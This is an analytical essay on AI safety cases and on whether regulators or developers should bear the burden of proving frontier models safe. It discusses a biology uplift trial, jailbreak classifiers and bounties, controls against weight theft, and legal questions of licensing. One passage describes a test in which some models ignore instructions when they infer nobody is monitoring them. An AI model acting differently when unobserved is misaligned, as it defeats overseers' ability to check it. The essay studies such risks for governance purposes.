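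Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

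A headline that AI "did not help novices" would overstate the result, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few novices succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have found no significant effect about 64% of the time if AI had doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had made no difference. On Sober's measure, the result therefore favors "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a ratio of 0.95/0.64, or only about 1.5. Against a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is about 3.5.

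As in any equivalence test, whether the result is reassuring also depends on the margin, here the largest increase in success that a regulator would tolerate. The whole interval falls within a threefold margin, but its upper limit of 2.62 is above a 1.5-fold margin, so the trial would not show that the models met the stricter standard. At that upper limit, about 173 novices in 1,000 would complete the three tasks with AI, compared with about 66 without it.

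The tasks also differed from a real attempt to build a weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But they could work only during the sessions, had just four hours of training in using AI, and often used it in limited ways. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. A more skilled user might have got more out of the same models. All the participants were novices, so the trial did not measure how much AI would help a trained virologist.

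The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. The result can't be assumed to hold for models released a year later. If a model helps novices, a more capable successor probably will too, but a model's failure to help them is no reason to expect its successor to fail. Developers can also fix some of the causes of failure. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialized systems make fewer errors of this kind. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst the most advanced AI could do.

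Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 could help people with a basic scientific education, and about four fifths of the participants came from scientific or technical fields. The trial does not settle whether Anthropic was right to worry. Even eight weeks of work by 153 people was not enough to distinguish a useless assistant from one that doubled a novice's odds of success, and developers had released newer models by the time the researchers published the results.

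### What the published reports leave out

Most of the evidence companies publish comes from cheaper tests, such as questions about laboratory methods. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complains that companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety. He also thinks they elicit too little of their models' capabilities and share too little information for outsiders to tell how much this matters.

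*New website analyzing AI companies model evals* gives the example of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that o3 could not yet do this. But o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the rest. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion or what results would have changed it.

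OpenAI may still have been right about o3. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could use o3 and other models with strong test scores, and few of them finished. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. But that trial came later, and OpenAI's report did not explain how expert-level scores supported the conclusion that novices would gain little.

Other reviewers have found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, and recommends more openness where companies still disclose little. These omissions matter more when a report claims that a model lacks a dangerous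 capability than when it claims that the model has one. Readers need to know how long a tester tried before they can judge her claim that a model can't write a working attack, but few people will ask once she has shown that it can.

### Proving that safeguards work

Once a developer stops claiming that a capability is missing, it has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Stein-Perlman notes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up to his criticism of the reports, that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all started saying that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They therefore had to stop extremists from misusing the models through the companies' own services, and from stealing the weights and running the models without filters.

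For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, AI systems that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. It also offered rewards to people who could get past them. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data can leave its systems. The weights are a large file, so copying them out under these limits would take a long time, and the company hopes to notice a theft before it is complete.

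This claim is also a negative, since the developer is saying that no attacker will get through. Anthropic narrowed it by focusing on "universal jailbreaks", which work consistently and let an attacker extract long, detailed instructions. It did not try to block every trick, or every easily found fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

A claim that safeguards work has a practical advantage over a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If someone finds a new way past a filter, the developer can usually fix the filter, but if someone finds an unexpected capability, the claim of inability is refuted. Fixing the filter does not help, however, once someone has stolen the weights.

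Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters worked, though not a complete safety case, and that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters. He called xAI's claims dubious because its model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, but he allowed that its safeguards might be narrow by design. He was more skeptical about protection against theft, because the companies either did not claim to be secure against groups of hackers or made claims he found hard to believe. Anthropic, for instance, had changed its security standard to exclude some insiders with access to its systems shortly before it had to meet the standard.

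Buhl and colleagues were right that developers would have to move beyond arguing inability, and developers did so within about a year of the paper. They also seem to have been right that the evidence for the other arguments was less mature.

### An objection from safety engineers

Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants do not normally wait until a product is finished to argue that it is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers have proposed doing roughly that. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case should likewise begin with the first plans for a system and continue until its owner retires the system.

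In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans. Feakins and colleagues also object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. A plan for responding to an attack does not by itself show that the risk is acceptable. Without an argument linking its evidence to its claims, a safety case can become "paper safety", like the one that failed to protect the crew of the Nimrod.

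An AI developer that followed their advice would record the dangers it had found, what it had done about each one, and who had accepted the remaining risk. It might remove material about dangerous pathogens from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and add filters for cases where the model does not refuse. Like other design evidence, removing the material would also make a test that found no dangerous capability more convincing.

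The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate how an engine will behave, but nobody can yet predict an AI model's abilities from its design. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries will be hard to apply. The work they criticize is also early, and Buhl and colleagues had already briefly recommended building the safety case during development and updating it after release. But the main objection from Feakins and colleagues still holds, because a developer that relies on tests of the finished model leaves out much of what it could know.

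### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to start earlier, by producing structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

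Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's training safety rules in 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the training run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

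These rules put the burden of proof on the team that wants to train the model, since one unconvinced reviewer can stop the training. The dissenting report is a sensible answer to Leveson's worry that people who have to argue for safety will look only for evidence of it. The team argues mostly from control, with some evidence of trustworthiness, as Buhl and colleagues expected developers of more capable models to do. It does not have to show that the model is incapable of harm.

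Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was unsure in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release. Auditors and an oversight committee can examine the safety case, but everyone who can veto a training run works for OpenAI.

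## Arguments for and against placing the burden on AI developers

OpenAI makes its teams justify each training run, but it can drop that rule at any time. Some people want the law to go further and require every leading developer to convince someone outside the company that its model is safe.

An early version of this idea appeared in a 2023 post on an online forum about AI risk. The post criticized some testers for treating a model as safe whenever they failed to find a danger in it. It proposed that companies supply evidence of safety and that the government, or a government-approved body, review it, much as the FDA reviews drug trials.

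### What developers would have to show

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes how a regulator could place the burden of proof on developers. The regulator would list the main kinds of risk and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that their risks stay below these limits. The paper's examples are 1 in 100,000 for a biological attack that threatens global security and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that catches society unprepared. It offers these numbers only as illustrations and does not say whether the limits apply to each model or each year.

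Developers could offer evidence about how a model behaves, how it works inside and how they trained it. Wasil and colleagues suggest a way to test the tools developers use to look inside a model. Someone trains a hundred models that give identical answers under examination, but some of them ignore instructions when their input suggests that nobody is monitoring them. The developer then has to identify those models with its tools. If it can't, the tools are poor evidence that its own model is honest. Developers would also have to show that they protect the model from theft and can respond to an emergency.

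According to the paper, little of this evidence existed in 2024. Research on how models work internally had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and there were few formal guarantees for leading models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for aviation-style testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He had earlier supported only disclosure laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thought the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had changed that. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

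The comparison with aircraft suggests a heavier burden than Amodei may intend. An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets published standards, so the design is not approved if the evidence is unclear. Amodei writes that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which sounds similar. But he also writes that the government could act once someone has determined that the risks are unacceptable. Under that rule, a model would stay on sale if the tests were inconclusive.

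OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that policymakers would still have to build most of the institutions it relies on.

### Reasons to burden the developer

Developers hold most of the evidence. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Companies often refuse to give unaffiliated researchers full access to models and training data.

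By itself, this argument better supports making developers hand over evidence than making them lose when the evidence is unclear. A regulator with full access to a developer's records could, in principle, make its own case, like the parents in *Schaffer v. Weast*.

The regulator may not be able to afford to prove that an AI system is harmful. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, gives the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, as $15 million. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research has more than 60 times as much. If the government has to prove danger, a small testing office will miss some dangers, and the models that have them will go on sale. The developer also gains little by looking for them. Before 2016, American chemical companies were in the same position, because a company that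 ran no tests had nothing to report.

Some mistakes would also be permanent. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. It also can't fully compensate the victims if the damage exceeds everything it owns. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that governments have usually acted after a disaster. The United States, for example, created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They fear that waiting for a disaster would be too late for advanced AI.

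Supporters also point to other hazardous industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, expect a reactor's designers to show that damage to the core will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks AI is different because its suggested risks range from bioweapons to job losses, and experts disagree about many of them. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, study a limited set of accidents that could damage the core, and drug trials measure health effects that researchers have chosen in advance.

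The history of those industries supports him to some extent. Legislators mostly imposed the burden after accidents had shown what to test for, as the poisonous solvent of 1937 did for drugs. The proposal for AI is meant to impose the burden before an accident, so nobody has a tested list of what the developer should prove.

### Would it amount to a ban?

One reader of the 2023 forum post replied that its proposal, taken literally, would ban AI development, because nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. The reader expected looser versions to go wrong too, since companies might have to write thousands of pages to satisfy an office, or prove something narrow that has little to do with safety, such as that a model never prints a racial slur.

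Another reader agreed with the post but preferred the term "burden of evidence". Under this burden, a company would report how hard it had tried to make the model misbehave and what it had found.

Whether the burden of proof amounts to a ban depends mainly on the standard of proof. Food law requires only reasonable certainty that an additive is harmless, a standard companies regularly meet. The post, however, meant something closer to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and admitted that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would meet it. At that standard, the critic was right that the burden amounts to a ban, at least for now. A burden of evidence avoids a ban, but a hard search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that it was likely to find the danger.

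Other readers worried about the opposite failure, that a weak test would become the official definition of safety. A model might learn to hide its intentions from testers, and detecting this could be harder than training an honest model. A regulator that looked only at test results would give companies no credit for better training. The author answered that regulators should also accept evidence about training.

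Karnofsky thinks that rigorous risk management for AI could take decades, so he rejects waiting for it before either building AI or making any rules. He wants companies to adopt rough commitments now, such as adding certain protections once a model passes a certain test, and to revise them often. This approach is sensible for mistakes we can survive but less reassuring for one that kills a great many people, since there may be no chance to revise the rule first.

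### Officials without a standard

President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order on AI states that it creates no mandatory licensing, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Later that month, Dean Ball, who had contributed to the administration's AI strategy as a White House staffer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had created licensing anyway. The post opens with a disclaimer that it is not OpenAI's view. By then, the government had suspended public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

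Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. Officials will be blamed for letting a dangerous model through, but probably not for delaying a harmless one. Ball expected them to keep saying no as long as they had no standard to point to.

He thought delay had drawbacks. Companies earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week matters. They also learn how to improve safeguards from large numbers of users. And if only a few powerful organizations can use the best models, they may become even more powerful.

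Officials eventually agreed, and Fable was back by July 17 with tighter safeguards, according to Londoño (2026) in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. But he complains that the public still did not know what had made it too dangerous or what had made it safe enough. Londoño, who works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval. Even so, he thinks the informal system may be worse, because a licensing law would at least require the government to give reasons and let companies appeal.

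This is a good objection to an unwritten burden, but supporters can reply that the standard should be published. More than a dozen organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), took this position in a letter to the Senate that September, asking for binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits. Ball doubts that setting such standards would be easy. He warned that a standard written in June might be out of date by September.

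### Cost, politics and competitors

Proving safety costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even voluntary review could favor established companies.

The usual reply to concerns about cost is to exempt small developers. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would protect start-ups from the cost, but a small company could still train a dangerous model. Anthropic, which is one of the large companies that could afford to comply, accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold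 based on capabilities may make more sense later.

Daniel Castro opposes any requirement for approval before release. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he observes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop a model in months. Mark and Scher favor approval, but they also worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow.

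Castro adds that officials could use a licensing power to punish a company they disliked. He thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up the company's products. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would make abuse harder, but they would also stop the agency from acting on a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed.

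Castro's other argument is that foreign developers would carry on and publish models that anyone can download. How much this matters depends on how close those models are in capability to the restricted one. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking an American model prevents little harm, and wrongly releasing it would do less damage than it first appears. If the foreign models are a year behind, a block might allow a year to repair vulnerable software. Castro wants vulnerable systems made more secure in any case, and supporters of licensing could agree.

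### Why drug approval fits poorly

In 2023 many people proposed testing AI models before release, the way the FDA has companies test drugs. Regulators and industry leaders were both asking for stronger standards at the time, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, finds several weaknesses in the comparison.

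One argument against placing the burden on AI developers is that an AI product is hard to define. A pill's ingredients stay the same after approval, but a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs another approval.

Drug trials also measure how often harms occur, such as how many patients per thousand develop a rash. No such frequencies exist for the worst harms from AI, and experts may not even agree on what could happen. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while a model that helps someone release a pathogen endangers people who have never used it, so a trial on volunteers would not reveal the harm. Finally, several parties share responsibility for what an AI system does, including the developer, the business that builds a product on the model and the user.

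Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit AI poorly, but they do not rule out approval altogether. They think governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. Their criticisms also do not show that the government should carry the burden instead, because if nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, a regulator would find it as hard to prove as a developer would to disprove.

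### The free-speech objection

Castro also compares AI models to publications and says that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. This is a little too strong, since *Freedman v. Maryland* allowed film licensing if the censor went to court quickly and proved his case. Still, if releasing a model is protected speech, and a license restricts it because of its content, the Constitution may put the burden of proof on the government whatever Congress prefers.

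The answer may differ between parts of an AI system. Courts have said most about source code, which programmers write and other people can read. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, to get an export license before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing scheme lacked the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

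Two other appeals courts then agreed that source code can be speech, but both said that what the code does also matters. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function.

Model weights are harder to describe as speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that they are instructions to a machine. They consist of billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer cannot learn what a model does by reading them. He also argues that weights do not count as speech just because people can learn about the model by studying them. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works, and that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach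 bank robbery.

Mark and Scher agree that the weights are probably unprotected, but think the training algorithms are protected. A summary of their work, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes it as a starting point "rather than the final word".

Rozenshtein makes an exception for users, who may have a right to use a model even if nobody has a right to publish its weights, just as the government cannot ban a video game on the ground that its machine code is unreadable. He thinks this right seldom protects the weights, because most people use models through a company's service. However, a release license would also restrict that service, so the exception could be important.

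Scholars disagree more about what models write. Salib (2024) argues that an AI's answer is not the speech of the person who asked, just as a human expert's answer would not be. Nor is it the developer's speech, just as a child's words are not its parents' speech. He concludes that the answer is not protected speech because it has no protected speaker, though he accepts that weaker protection applies when the government regulates tools that help people speak.

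Lawyers on the other side focus on the people who use AI to write and the people who read the results. Lyons (2026) thinks many chatbot outputs are protected (*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, and they cite rulings that listeners have rights even when the speaker is a foreign propagandist. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* claims that most current proposals would fail strict scrutiny. Its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, so its argument may not apply to a rule about weapons.

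In 2025, a federal judge in Florida became the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. The mother of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company whose chatbot he had used. The judge said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that early stage, and the case then settled. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether model weights or outputs are protected speech, or whether requiring a license to release a model is a prior restraint.

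Mark and Scher think a law placing the burden of proof on AI developers could be a prior restraint and still be lawful, provided it includes procedural safeguards. They expect much more trouble for a law that kept AI research secret, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a federal judge did bar the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

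*Freedman* might not apply to a licensing law that regulated a model's actions rather than the content of its output. Chicago did not have to go to court each time it refused a park permit, because its reasons did not depend on anyone's message. A rule about whether a model can break into a power grid by itself looks similar. The comparison is weaker for a rule about whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, because an explanation is a message. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, because the ban depended on what the speakers said, but it upheld the ban. The government could therefore defend a rule about biological weapons too, but it might have to produce the evidence itself.

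### Obscenity and hazardous capabilities compared

If the courts let Congress choose who bears the burden of proof, the reasons for placing it on the prosecutor in an obscenity trial give some idea of what Congress should consider.

| | Obscenity | Hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Which error is worse | Usually wrongful restriction, which silences lawful work | Possibly wrongful release, which could kill many people |
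| Who has the evidence | Both sides can read the book | Mostly the developer, which may not know the answer |
| Whether the error can be reversed | A wrongly banned book can go back on sale, though a bookseller may have gone to prison | A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |
| Whether a test exists | Jurors apply a vague standard to a finished work | Tests can reveal a capability but seldom rule one out |
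| Who decides | A jury or judge | Usually the developer, or an agency under a licensing law |

The best reason to treat AI systems differently from content is that errors about them can be more serious. If a jury wrongly acquits the seller of an obscene book, little may follow, but a wrongly released model might contribute to a massacre. This reason applies only to models that might do so, however, and blocking a harmless model also means losing its benefits, for instance if scientists would have used it to find a drug.

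Without a good test for harm, whichever side carries the burden of proof will often lose. Who carries it therefore matters more than in an obscenity trial, where jurors can at least read the book and form a view.

One argument against simply moving the burden to developers is that whoever decides whether they have met it may not be impartial. Jurors in a bookseller's trial have no stake in the result and no further role after the verdict. An agency that licenses models would deal with the same few companies for years, and its leaders would answer to a president who may favor some companies over others. Developers would be no better as judges, because they profit from releasing their models.

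### Designs in between

A law can split the burden by requiring the government to prove something simple first, after which the developer has to explain why its model is not dangerous. The EU does this with its presumption about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the standard in *Morrison v. California*, a large training run is rather weak grounds for demanding an explanation, since most large models will never hurt anyone. A test result would be better grounds. If untrained people with the model's help solve as many hacking challenges as apprentices do, it seems fair to ask the developer why criminals would not benefit too. An outsider would have to run the test, because companies testing their own models would have a reason to test badly.

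Another design makes developers produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion on the government. Much of Anthropic's framework works this way. Developers would test their models, publish the results and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. The agency could seek penalties if the evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, or if the evaluation or the developer's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers could therefore face penalties for missing evidence but not for ambiguous evidence.

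Requiring developers to test their systems and report the results deals well with the problem that developers hold the evidence. It can't become a ban, because any company can comply by running the tests and reporting what it finds. It would not help with a model that nobody understands even after thorough testing. It may also raise a smaller First Amendment question than requiring developers to prove their systems harmless. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A report on test results is more factual than those reports, so a First Amendment objection to it looks weaker.

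A third possibility is a standard that rises with the severity of the harm, as in the examples from *Affirmative safety*. Under the error-cost formula, a limit of 1 in 1,000 makes sense if wrongful release is 999 times as bad as wrongful restriction, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 if it is 99,999 times as bad. Canada's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *R v Labaye*.

Testing can't always show that a model meets such limits. Suppose everyone agrees before the tests that releasing a model has a 1% chance of leading to disaster. To bring this below 1 in 1,000, the tests would have to catch about 90% of the models that would cause one. To bring it below 1 in 100,000, they would have to catch about 99.9%, and nobody has a thousand known disasters to check that figure against. For the worst harms, a developer would have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as what it left out of the training data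 or how well its safeguards work. If that evidence is also weak, a strict limit would in effect ban the model's release, as critics fear.

The government could also be allowed to briefly block a release while a court decides. Anthropic suggests that an agency might have to sue for any remedy, but could impose a temporary one itself if a catastrophe was imminent. The temporary order would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. This is close to what *Freedman* allows a film censor. It limits the harm from a mistake by either side, because the agency can stop a release quickly and the company knows when the restraint will end.

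If Ball is right about how developers earn their money, a 30-day hold costs them more than it seems to, because it uses up a quarter of a four-month lead over competitors. Thirty days may also be too short to learn much, since even the eight-week laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive. The judge may still be unsure when the hold ends, and the law must specify who loses in that case.

The hold would be more useful if developers had to submit their test records before release, so that the agency did not spend the month asking for them. It is also easier to justify when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because a court has to act before publication, whereas it can order a company to withdraw a model later if the company offers it only through its own service.
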